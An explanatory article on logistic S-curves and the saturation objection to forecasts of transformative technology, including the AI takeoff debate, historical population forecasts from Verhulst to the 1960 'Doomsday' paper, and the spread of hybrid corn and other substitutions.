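# Logistic S-curves in technological progress, and whether a saturating curve can produce transformative outcomes

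## What a logistic curve is, and the objection from saturation

A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that describes a quantity growing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a fixed maximum. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised it in the 1830s to model population growth. Biologists have since applied it to bacteria and tumours, and economists and engineers to the spread and improvement of technologies. It is the best-known of the S-curves, or sigmoids, which share the same general shape but differ in detail.

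The lower part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so a trend that appears exponential may be the bottom of an S-curve. Sceptics of forecasts of transformative technological change often argue that every exponential eventually slows, so nobody can safely extrapolate one. How much this objection from saturation proves depends on some simple mathematics.

### The equation

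The logistic equation is

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

Here x is the size of what is growing, such as the number of deer in a forest or the share of households with a telephone, and t is time. The left side, dx/dt, is how fast x is rising at a given moment. The constant r is the rate at which x would grow if nothing limited it. For example, r = 0.5 per year means continuous growth at 50% a year, which compounds to about 65% over twelve months. K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity.

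The bracket, (1 − x/K), is the fraction of the ceiling still unused, and it alone slows the growth. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is approximately dx/dt = r·x, which is exponential growth. The bracket falls to one half when x reaches half of K, and to zero at the ceiling. The percentage growth rate, r·(1 − x/K), therefore falls in a straight line as x rises.

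OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, illustrates the effect with white-tailed deer in Kentucky. A herd with plenty of food and no hunters or other predators doubles every three years, which corresponds to an r of about 0.23. But OpenStax's herd is already close to its carrying capacity, so under the logistic equation it falls far short of doubling in three years.

The shortest way to solve the equation is to look at the ratio x/(K − x), the part of the ceiling already filled divided by the part still empty. If x obeys the logistic equation, this ratio grows exponentially at the rate r from beginning to end, with no bend anywhere. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), a paper on technologies for generating power, recommends plotting data in this form, because a logistic trend then shows up as a steady exponential. Turning the ratio back into x gives

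x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

where x₀ is the present level and the term e^(−rt) shrinks towards zero as time passes, leaving x ever closer to K.

A logistic curve grows fastest in absolute terms at its inflection point, or bend. Its second derivative is r·(1 − 2x/K)·dx/dt, which is zero when x = K/2, so the curve bends at exactly half its ceiling. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve, bends at about 37% of its ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, identifies these two as the curves that technology forecasters use most. A forecaster who sees growth begin to slow therefore has to assume a particular curve before concluding that half the rise is still to come.

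An S-curve has no natural boundary between "slow growth" and "rapid growth". Researchers who study diffusion usually summarise a logistic curve by its midpoint and the time it takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is about 4.4/r. Levinson notes in *The 'b's' Knees* (2026) that other customary rules place the rapid phase between 21% and 79%, or between 12% and 88%, and that the choice among them is a convention.

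Unlike logistic growth, exponential and hyperbolic growth have no ceiling. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the quantity doubles at equal intervals. Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with the quantity's size, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Headroom, and why a much higher ceiling buys little time

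The useful number for forecasting is the headroom, H = K/x₀, which is how many times larger the quantity can still become. The solution above gives the time until the bend as ln(H − 1)/r, where ln is the natural logarithm. Because logarithms grow slowly, enormous differences in headroom make only modest differences to this time.

Suppose two quantities stand at 1 today and have r = 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 10 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The first is now growing at 0.45 a year and reaches its inflection point in about 4.4 years. The second is growing at 0.4995 a year and reaches its inflection point in about 13.8 years.

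| Years from now | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 129 | 148 |
| 13.8 | 9.9 | 498 | 992 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 957 | 22,026 |

The curves look much alike up to the present. Over the past five years, the low-ceiling quantity has grown about elevenfold and the high-ceiling one about twelvefold. The high-ceiling curve levels off a hundred times higher, but its bend comes less than ten years later.

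The gap between 0.45 and 0.4995 would reveal the lower ceiling only to an observer who already knew r. Someone who measures a growth rate of 0.45 cannot tell from that figure whether r is 0.5 and the ceiling is close, or r is 0.45 and the ceiling is far off. The evidence for the low ceiling is the fall in the growth rate, from about 0.496 five years ago to 0.45 now, which noise in real data can obscure. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that early data carry a lot of information about the initial growth rate and very little about the ceiling or the date of the bend. As a result, forecasters who estimate ceilings from early data have often been badly wrong.

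### Adoption curves and capability curves

An S-curve can be an adoption curve, which shows the share of possible users who have taken up a technology, or a capability curve, which shows how well the technology performs on measures such as speed, density or efficiency. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) includes both kinds in one list of uses for the logistic, citing both Arnulf Grübler's studies of how canals, railways, motorways and airlines spread and a logistic model of the density of Intel's chips.

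The difference matters because the ceiling of an adoption curve is mostly known in advance. No more than 100% of households can own a refrigerator, for example. Sandberg and colleagues note that a known ceiling leaves the forecaster with one fewer number to estimate. It also makes the filled-to-empty ratio easy to plot, since calculating that ratio requires a value for K. There is some doubt about who counts as a possible user, but much less than there is about the ceiling on a capability. That ceiling may be physical, as with the strength of a material; economic, when further improvement costs more than anyone will pay; or unknown.

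Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who by his own count had fitted some 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that logistic growth needs a "species" able to multiply and a niche of limited size for it to fill. Adoption of a technology meets both conditions fairly well, because users recruit other users and there are only so many people. Capability meets them loosely. An aircraft's speed does not reproduce, though knowledge of how to raise it accumulates, and it is often unclear what the niche for a capability would be.

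The choice of what to measure can determine the forecast. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. The first levels off, while the second implies that quarterly revenue will peak and then fall toward zero. Which is right depends on whether Microsoft is a passing phenomenon or a permanent one, and the forecaster has to judge that separately from the curve fitting.

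Much of the objection's force comes from adoption curves, where saturation is certain and the ceiling is obvious, but most of the disputed forecasts are about capability.

### The objection, and the three claims inside it

In its strongest form, the objection is that anything that compounds uses up a finite supply of something, such as food, customers, money or untried ideas. An exponential formula has no term for the shortage, so it must eventually fail, and only the timing is uncertain. A logistic curve fits the early data about as well and does include such a term. Anyone who extrapolates the exponential anyway is choosing a model that is sure to be false over one that at least has the right shape. The odds also favor an end to growth, because a single bottleneck is enough to stop it.

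This argument makes three claims: that growth ends, that it ends soon, and that it ends below the level that matters.

The mathematics implies only that exponential growth must end if a finite limit exists. If H is the ratio of the limit to the current level and r is the annual growth rate, an exponential reaches the limit after ln(H)/r years, and the formula is certainly wrong after that. This is true whether the limit is set by next year's budget or by the energy output of a galaxy. Exponential growth can also end without an S-curve, as when a colony of bacteria uses up the nutrients in its dish and collapses.

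To show that growth will end soon, a critic needs values for r and for the headroom, and the argument about bottlenecks does not provide them. That argument is a sound objection to forecasts of endless growth, which require that no constraint ever binds, but few forecasts are of that kind. A forecast that a quantity will rise a hundredfold requires only that no constraint binds before the rise is complete. Whether one does depends on the particular constraints.

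The claim that growth will end below the level that matters depends on whether the ceiling is below some threshold. Suppose that in the example above the threshold is 100. The quantity with a ceiling of 10 never reaches it. A pure exponential with r = 0.5 reaches it in 9.2 years, and the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 takes 9.4 years, crossing before its curve visibly bends. Saturation delays the crossing by only two and a half months. Even if the threshold is 900, the delay is only about four and a half years. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the ceiling is above or below the threshold.

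When growth is fast, the bend can come early and still be at a high level. With r = 0.5 and a ceiling a million times the present level, the bend comes in under 28 years. A critic could therefore be right that the trend will break within a generation, even though the quantity would first rise several hundred thousandfold. At r = 0.02, about the pace of a growing national economy, the bend is more than a century away even if the ceiling is only ten times the present level.

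A forecaster who extrapolates to a threshold still assumes that the ceiling is above it, and the logistic equation does not show whether it is. The ceiling of one technology may not be the ceiling for the task it performs. If a successor technology takes over, as has happened repeatedly in computing, performance on the task can keep rising after each technology's own curve flattens.

### Who presses the objection and who rejects it

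The current argument is mostly about artificial intelligence. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes all three claims. It argues that nothing grows exponentially for ever, that AI will soon run short of computing power, better algorithms, training data and new scientific knowledge, and that the world's unpredictability will limit what the resulting intelligence can do. The author puts the limit at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". The argument is weakest on algorithms, as the author conceded when readers replied. The human brain runs on about 12 watts and server farms use vastly more, so large gains in efficiency must be possible somewhere. One reader agreed that progress would look like a sigmoid but expected it to level off far above human level.

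More recent critics focus on timing. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) describes growing friction since 2025, caused by diminishing returns and limits on computing power, data and energy. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid whose inflection point had already passed, though they also called continued exponential growth plausible.

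On the other side, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) accepts that every exponential ends but argues that it need not end at the moment someone analyses it. The essay says sceptics should either model the process and show where it stops or, without a model, expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. That default is a rule of thumb for cases where little is known, and good knowledge of a particular bottleneck should override it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI systems, also expects a plateau, but one that could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. If so, a formula without a ceiling could hold for only a short time and still describe a very large rise in capability.

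### What counts as transformative

These disputes are usually about whether an outcome would be "transformative" in some sense. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The same standard can apply to any technology, so a transformative outcome is a change on that scale in how people live or produce.

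The bar for "transformative" AI is much higher than the everyday use of the word suggests. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI that changes how businesses run and surveillance that could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent still fall far short of that bar.

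A technology can be transformative through a level effect, which is a lasting one-time rise in output, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate of growth. For example, if an economy grows at 2% a year and a new technology raises output by half over twenty years and then adds nothing more, growth runs at about 4% during those twenty years and then returns to 2%. Output stays permanently 50% higher than it would otherwise have been. If an invention instead raised growth permanently from 2% to 3%, it would take about 42 years to add the same 50%, and the gap would then keep growing without limit.

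Once a technology reaches its ceiling, its own improvement and spread add nothing further to growth, so on its own it leaves a level effect. It can leave a growth effect only if it makes people permanently quicker at finding other improvements. But a level effect can be large or small. Had the technology in the example raised output tenfold over its twenty years, growth would have run above 14% a year throughout, and people living through it would have struggled to tell from the growth figures alone whether the rise would stop.

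## Population forecasts and the difficulty of locating a ceiling

The logistic curve was first used to forecast population, and those forecasts are now old enough to judge. The forecasters put the ceiling in the wrong place, by a factor of more than four for the world as a whole, even though population should suit the method because people multiply, land is finite, and governments take a census every ten years or so.

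### Verhulst's two ceilings for Belgium

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows exponentially, while its food supply grows at most linearly. He described checks on population growth, such as famine and late marriage, but gave no law for how they strengthen as a country's population rises. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet proposed one in 1835, by analogy with a body falling through air, and asked his former pupil Verhulst to test it.

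Verhulst treated Quetelet's law as one guess among several, as Delmas (2004) recounts in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population*. In a notice of 1838 he tried subtracting from exponential growth an amount proportional to the square of the population, its cube, its fourth power or its logarithm. All four gave similar results, so he kept the square because it was the simplest, which gave the logistic equation. He warned that the observations were too few to establish the true law.

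In 1845 he named the curve "logistic" and showed how to find its ceiling from three counts taken at equal intervals, P₀, P₁ and P₂:

K = P₁·(P₀P₁ + P₁P₂ − 2P₀P₂) / (P₁² − P₀P₂)

The denominator measures how far growth has slowed. If the population multiplies by the same factor in both intervals, P₁² equals P₀P₂, so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. For Belgium, Verhulst used 3.627 million people in 1815, 4.247 million in 1830 and 4.801 million in 1845. The growth factor fell from 1.17 to 1.13, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 6.6 million.

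Two years later he abandoned this equation for one in which the number of people added each year, rather than the percentage growth rate, falls in a straight line to zero as the population grows. Belgium had added 620,000 people in the first fifteen years and 554,000 in the second, about 11% fewer. If every later fifteen-year increase shrinks in the same proportion, the population levels off at about 9.4 million. Both curves fit the same three counts exactly, so there was no way to choose between them from the counts alone. Both turned out to be wrong, since Belgium had 11 million people by 2015, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015).

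### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

Verhulst's work was forgotten for about eighty years. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, both of Johns Hopkins University, arrived at the same equation without knowing of his work. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints much of their argument. Pearl and Reed wanted a better way to estimate population between censuses, and also a general law of population growth. They assumed that growth is proportional to the population already present and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support". Settlers in an empty country have large families and urge friends to join them, and both habits weaken as the land fills.

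Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197.27 million. The curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, and putting those three counts into Verhulst's formula gives the same ceiling. Its inflection point falls in about 1914, so the data stopped just short of it, at 47% of the ceiling.

*The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) checked the forecast against three later censuses. The table below extends the comparison to 2000, using counts from Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

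| Census | Forecast (millions) | Count (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |

This forecast was excellent for forty years but then failed badly, and the US population passed 200 million in 1968. Pearl and colleagues had refitted the curve in 1940, after a decade of slow growth, and lowered the ceiling to 184 million, which the population passed in the early 1960s. The Texas A&M fit, which uses every census up to 2000, has a ceiling of 442.5 million and an inflection point in the 1970s.

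Census errors cannot explain a miss this large. If any one of the three counts that fix the curve had been wrong by 3%, Verhulst's formula would have put the ceiling between 179 and 223 million.

Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would keep to its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" changed the climate, economy or society in which it had been growing. If one did, they would fit a new curve. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a failed forecast can always count as evidence of changed conditions. It also doesn't help forecasters recognize such a change as it happens. In 1940 Pearl and colleagues could not tell whether the gap of nearly 4% between the forecast and the actual population was a passing fluctuation or a new trend, and hoped to decide in 1950.

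The British statistician Udny Yule had already suggested in 1925 that the population of an agricultural country may pass from one logistic cycle into another, faster one when the country begins to industrialise. Shulman also reprints the lecture in which he made this suggestion.

### When the ceiling moves

Verhulst thought that the extent and fertility of a country's land limited its population. Extent is fixed, but fertility can change, and a country can import food. Quetelet had noted in 1835 that England could exchange its manufactures for food. Between 1900 and 2000 the world's population roughly quadrupled, from 1.6 to 6.1 billion, while grain production rose nearly fivefold. Pearl put the limit for the world at 2 billion, which the population had passed by 1930.

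Nautilus describes how the mathematician Joel Cohen collected dozens of estimates of how many people the Earth can support, ranging from under 1 billion to over 1 trillion. He blamed this spread on the assumption that K, the carrying capacity, is constant. People use up resources, but they also irrigate fields and invent machines, so an additional person may raise the ceiling or lower it.

The logistic equation behaves differently if the ceiling K can rise. Growth in that equation slows as the fraction x/K increases, where x is the population. If K rises in proportion to the population, the fraction stays constant and growth remains exponential. If K rises faster than the population, the fraction falls and the growth rate climbs. A forecaster who fits a constant K to such a history will find that the estimated ceiling rises with each new census, as the American one did after 1940.

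### The opposite error: a population that reached infinity

In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois took the idea of mutual help to its limit. The logistic suits fruit flies in milk bottles, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday*, because flies can only compete with one another. Humans communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with population, where the logistic makes it fall. Fitting the result to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they found

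N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. This is hyperbolic growth. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and from the decimal they derived a mock-precise date, Friday 13 November, with a stated margin of 5.5 years either way.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in Science in 1960, fitted world population to a curve that reaches infinity on the date in its title. The fit was close, with a typical deviation of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The predicted date also seemed to become more precise as data accumulated. The paper calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and put its own accuracy at about ten years. The joke had a serious purpose, since the paper urged governments to hold families to a little over two children.

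The trend broke almost at once. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Alexander's *1960* (2019) takes this slowdown as the end of the hyperbola. But the break did not show in the population total for decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the world had slightly more people than the formula gave. By then the formula required growth of 3% a year, and actual growth was about half that. By 2010 the formula gave 11 billion people, when the world had about 7 billion.

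The date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. In 2015 the United Nations projected 11.2 billion by the end of the century. Its 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then declining slowly. The UN bases these figures on assumptions about births, deaths and migration, and does not fit an S-curve to the total. The expected peak also differs from the one Malthus and Verhulst had in mind, because it comes mainly from people having fewer children and hardly at all from food shortages.

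### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Pearl and Reed erred because conditions changed, but noise alone can cause a miss as large, even when the ceiling never moves.

Take a logistic with r = 0.5 a year and a true ceiling of 100. An observer records it at three dates two years apart, gets the first and last readings exactly right, and makes a 2% error in the middle one. Verhulst's formula then gives these ceilings:

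| True readings | Ceiling if the middle reading is 2% too high | Ceiling if it is 2% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 4.7, 11.9 | 58 | 600 |
| 4.7, 11.9, 26.9 | 78 | 150 |
| 26.9, 50.0, 73.1 | 94 | 109 |
| 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 | 96 | 107 |

With the earliest readings, a 2% error in one direction gives a ceiling ten times higher than the same error in the other. The quantity multiplies by 2.64 in the first two years and by 2.51 in the next two, and this 5% drop in the growth factor is the only evidence of a ceiling in these readings. A middle reading 2% too low hides most of the drop, and one 3% too low makes growth appear to speed up, so the formula gives no ceiling. Once the readings span the inflection point, the growth factor falls much more steeply, and the same 2% error moves the ceiling by less than 10%.

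Data from beyond the inflection point do little to locate the ceiling if they span only a short stretch of the curve. Verhulst's Belgian counts all lay beyond the inflection point of his 1845 curve, but they covered only the part from 55% to 73% of its ceiling. If the 1830 count had been 1% higher, his formula would have given a ceiling of 5.8 million. A count 1% lower would have given 9.7 million, and one 2% lower would have given no ceiling.

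Real fits use more than three readings, so some of the error averages out. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the remaining error by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence. Modis later quoted the same rule with 95% confidence. He also warned that fitting programs tend to give low ceilings, because the fitted curve will flatten as early as the data allow. To compensate, he made several fits with different weights and kept the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he pointed out that this was within his margin of error.

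The rule is hard to apply when it matters, because nobody can tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. Its 20% margin also allows only for noise, since it comes from simulations in which the ceiling is fixed. Pearl and Reed had very nearly half of their fitted curve and far better data than the rule requires. A 20% margin around their ceiling runs from 158 to 237 million, but the 2000 census counted 281 million. Their forecast failed because the ceiling changed, and the margin doesn't account for that.

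Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters also tend to place the inflection point too early. When they repeatedly fitted a logistic to a simulated epidemic as cases accumulated, each fit made before the real inflection point put it close to the date of the fit. Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic erred in the same direction. A paper published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was already at least ten times that.

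More precise data would not always reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow at a constant percentage rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited perfect data could not distinguish them. Similarly, if a product's first buyers are enthusiasts who behave unlike everyone else, their purchases may reveal nothing about how many other people will buy it. An article in Communications of the ACM nevertheless recommends estimating the final market from early sales with the Bass model, an S-curve with separate rates for spontaneous buyers and imitators, and fits one to Tesla's sales from 2008 to 2020. The fit is close, but Pearl and Reed's 1920 population curve also fit its data closely, and its ceiling proved too low.

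### What a fitted ceiling needs behind it

Modis allows forecasters to infer logistic growth from the shape of the data alone if the data already follow a large section of an S-curve. This is a weaker justification than showing that the growth resembles a species filling a limited niche. The American censuses show the risk of this inference, because by 1950 they had followed Pearl and Reed's curve to about three-quarters of its ceiling.

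A ceiling estimate is much more reliable when the forecaster can identify the finite resource and measure it without using the curve. This is possible for bacteria in a dish, because the experimenter decides how much food goes in.

The ceiling on oil production has been hard to locate, even though the amount of oil in the ground is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve for annual output, which corresponds to an S-curve in cumulative output, to predict that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe repeated later predictions that the peak was imminent, while production kept rising. The amount of oil worth extracting limits output and depends on prices and drilling methods as well as geology, so forecasters had no fixed figure to use as a ceiling.

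## Hybrid corn and synthetic fertiliser, two saturated technologies with lasting effects

Unlike oil production, the spread of a new seed has an obvious upper limit, reached when every field is planted with it. American farmers switched from ordinary to hybrid corn in under thirty years, and records of the switch became the standard example of an adoption curve. Yields per acre have kept rising for more than sixty years since. Much of the rise depended on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and the process that makes it is now close to a physical limit.

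### How hybrid corn spread

To make hybrid corn, breeders fertilise plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces weak but uniform "inbred lines", and then cross the lines. The offspring regain their vigour, and some yield well above the open-pollinated corn that farmers grew before, which the wind pollinated. The seed was too costly to sell until 1918, when Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station suggested crossing two hybrids, each bred from two inbred lines. Hybrids suited to the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, reached farmers in quantity in the early 1930s. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch, 2008) reports that hybrids covered 0.1% of US corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960.

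The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why the switch came so much earlier and faster in some places than in others. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He chose each ceiling, K, by eye, plotting the filled-to-empty ratio for several trial values and keeping the one that gave the straightest line. He then described each place by its origin (the date when hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling), its slope (the constant r) and its ceiling. The table converts some of the state slopes into the time taken to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

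| State | Origin | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 5.6 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Griliches attributed differences in the date of origin to the behaviour of seed producers. Hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing", since breeders had to develop new strains for each soil and climate, and companies went first where they expected to sell the most seed. That is why the business took off in Iowa and Illinois although the key invention came from Connecticut. His statistical evidence was mixed. Across states, the correlation between the density of corn land and the date of origin was only −0.44. It rose to −0.82 when he pooled districts that had started in the same year, but grouping places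 by the outcome under study tends to inflate a correlation. He also relied on conversations with seed company executives, who told him that market size governed their decisions.

The evidence on slopes and ceilings is better. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than open-pollinated corn on good and poor land alike, while a bag of seed cost about the same everywhere. A 20% gain adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50 and three on land that yields 15. Griliches therefore expected the switch to be fastest where farms had many acres of corn and high yields before hybrids arrived. Those two variables explained about two-thirds of the differences in slope among the states and 71% of the differences in ceiling. Among districts, the same two variables and a measure of capital together explained only 39% of the differences in ceiling. Where the average gain was small, some farmers would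 have lost money on hybrids, so adoption levelled off below 100%.

Both variables were on record before anyone sold hybrid seed, so a forecaster in 1930 could in principle have worked out which states would switch fastest and most completely. Pearl and Reed could not do the same for population. Exact ceilings were harder to predict. Griliches estimated ceilings between 53% and 60% for Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, but three years later, in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80%. He warned that better hybrids or better markets for corn would move a ceiling. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, but the level at which it stops depends on how good the technology becomes.

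The smooth fits also need some caution, because Griliches discovered that the government's statisticians had been instructed, "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." After going through their correspondence, he concluded that the instruction had made little difference, partly because the published figures still jumped from year to year. He treated the logistic only as a summary of the data, somewhat more sophisticated than an average.

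### The sociologists' objection

Rural sociologists had studied the same switch farmer by farmer. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Bryce Ryan had his assistant Neal Gross interview 300 farmers in two Iowa communities. Ryan's account of adoption stressed farmers' own experiments, opinion leaders and conversation among neighbours. Farmers were cautious, and almost none used hybrid seed for all their corn the first time they tried it.

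Everett Rogers and other sociologists objected that profit alone could not explain why farmers adopted new practices. Farmers usually took up a practice long after its advantage had been demonstrated, and those with the most to gain were often the last to change. The sociologists also found that the farmers who took up hybrid sorghum were more often those who had already taken up hybrid corn than those with the most to gain from sorghum.

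Griliches replied that personality and social standing might decide which farmer in a county adopted hybrids first, but that these differences largely averaged out in comparisons between regions. He had added an index of living standards to his comparison of states and found no significant effect. He admitted that it was hard to separate "poor people" from "poor corn", because they occurred in the same places. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but the land was bad for corn and hybrids spread slowly. In 1962 he conceded that if "profitability" included differences in information and attitudes to risk, his approach could be brought as close to the sociologists' as anyone wished.

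Later evidence supports the sociologists more strongly than that concession did. Skinner and Staiger (2005), in *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*, compared how quickly American states took up hybrid corn, tractors, home computers and beta blockers, a cheap drug that reduces deaths after heart attacks. States that adopted hybrid corn early in the 1930s and 1940s also tended to be early with beta blockers in 2000 and 2001, and corn yields cannot explain how doctors prescribe. Early adoption was correlated with high school graduation rates in 1928 and measures of community ties, but had little to do with income per head. Skinner and Staiger conclude that profit helps identify the early regions, and that education and social networks may explain why others lag so far behind.

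Sutch disputes the economic explanation for early adoption. Hybrids outyielded open-pollinated corn in nearly every district and year of the Iowa state field trials from 1926 to 1940, but he argues that the margin did not clearly pay for the seed when farmers planted in 1936. He attributes the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 then showed that some hybrids could survive where ordinary corn failed. If Sutch is right, profit explains the middle and end of Iowa's curve better than its beginning. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon 1980) re-examined the differences between states with later data and better methods, and Skinner and Staiger report that its results were similar to Griliches's.

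### Fisher and Pry's general formula

Two researchers at General Electric, John Fisher and Robert Pry, proposed that one formula describes the replacement of almost any technology by another. The model in Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, is

ln(f / (1 − f)) = r·(t − t_h)

where f is the new technology's share of the market, t is the date and t_h is the date when the share reaches one half. This is the logistic equation with the ceiling set at 100%. Fisher and Pry called the time from 10% to 90% the "takeover time".

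Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list the assumptions behind it. Many advances are new ways of meeting an existing need, new methods often replace old ones completely, and r does not change once the process is under way. Fisher and Pry tested this on 17 substitutions, and Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their results. Six of them show the range:

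| New technology and the one it replaced | Takeover time (years) | Date of 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic for hardwood floors | 25 | 1966 |
| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |

When Fisher and Pry rescaled each case by its own takeover time and midpoint, nearly all fell on one curve. The main exception was synthetic rubber, which governments pushed hard during the Second World War. The formula uses each product's share because booms and slumps affect the old and new products together. Soviet steelmaking also followed the formula, so the pattern does not seem to depend on free markets.

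The model's weakness is its assumption that a substitution will go to completion once it has a few percent of the market. The paper, published in 1971, forecast that the replacement of metal in car bodies would reach its midpoint ten years later, but car bodies are still mostly metal. Its list is made up largely of successful replacements, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a new technology reaches 5% of the market and then stalls. Even a full takeover can be temporary, as when open-hearth furnaces replaced the Bessemer process almost completely and then lost the market to basic-oxygen furnaces.

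Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the model to several competitors at once in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1978), but it did no better. Their roughly 300 fits to energy data matched the past very well, and they found that a new energy source took about a century to go from 1% to 50% of the world market. Their assumption that nuclear power would have 6% of the market in 2000 proved about right. But they also expected coal use to end relatively quickly, and the world now burns more than twice as much coal as it did in 1978. They acknowledged that their model could not predict the arrival of a new technology. They also noticed that growth often slows once a newcomer reaches 2 or 3% of the market and has to cover its own costs, so the earliest data are a poor guide to r.

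Dattee and colleagues point out that models of this kind usually treat the innovation as fixed. A 1936 hybrid and a 2025 hybrid count equally in the share of fields planted, although they are very different plants.

### Why corn yields kept rising

American corn yields averaged about 25 bushels an acre, with no clear trend, from 1866, when the official series begins, until the mid-1930s. If the switch to hybrids had brought only the 15 to 20% advantage that Griliches reported, yields would have risen to about 30 bushels and stayed there. By 1960, when hybrids had reached nearly every field and the adoption curve was almost flat, yields were already about 55 bushels. They averaged 135 in 2000 to 2002, and the Department of Agriculture's figure for 2025 is 186.5, more than triple the 1960 level.

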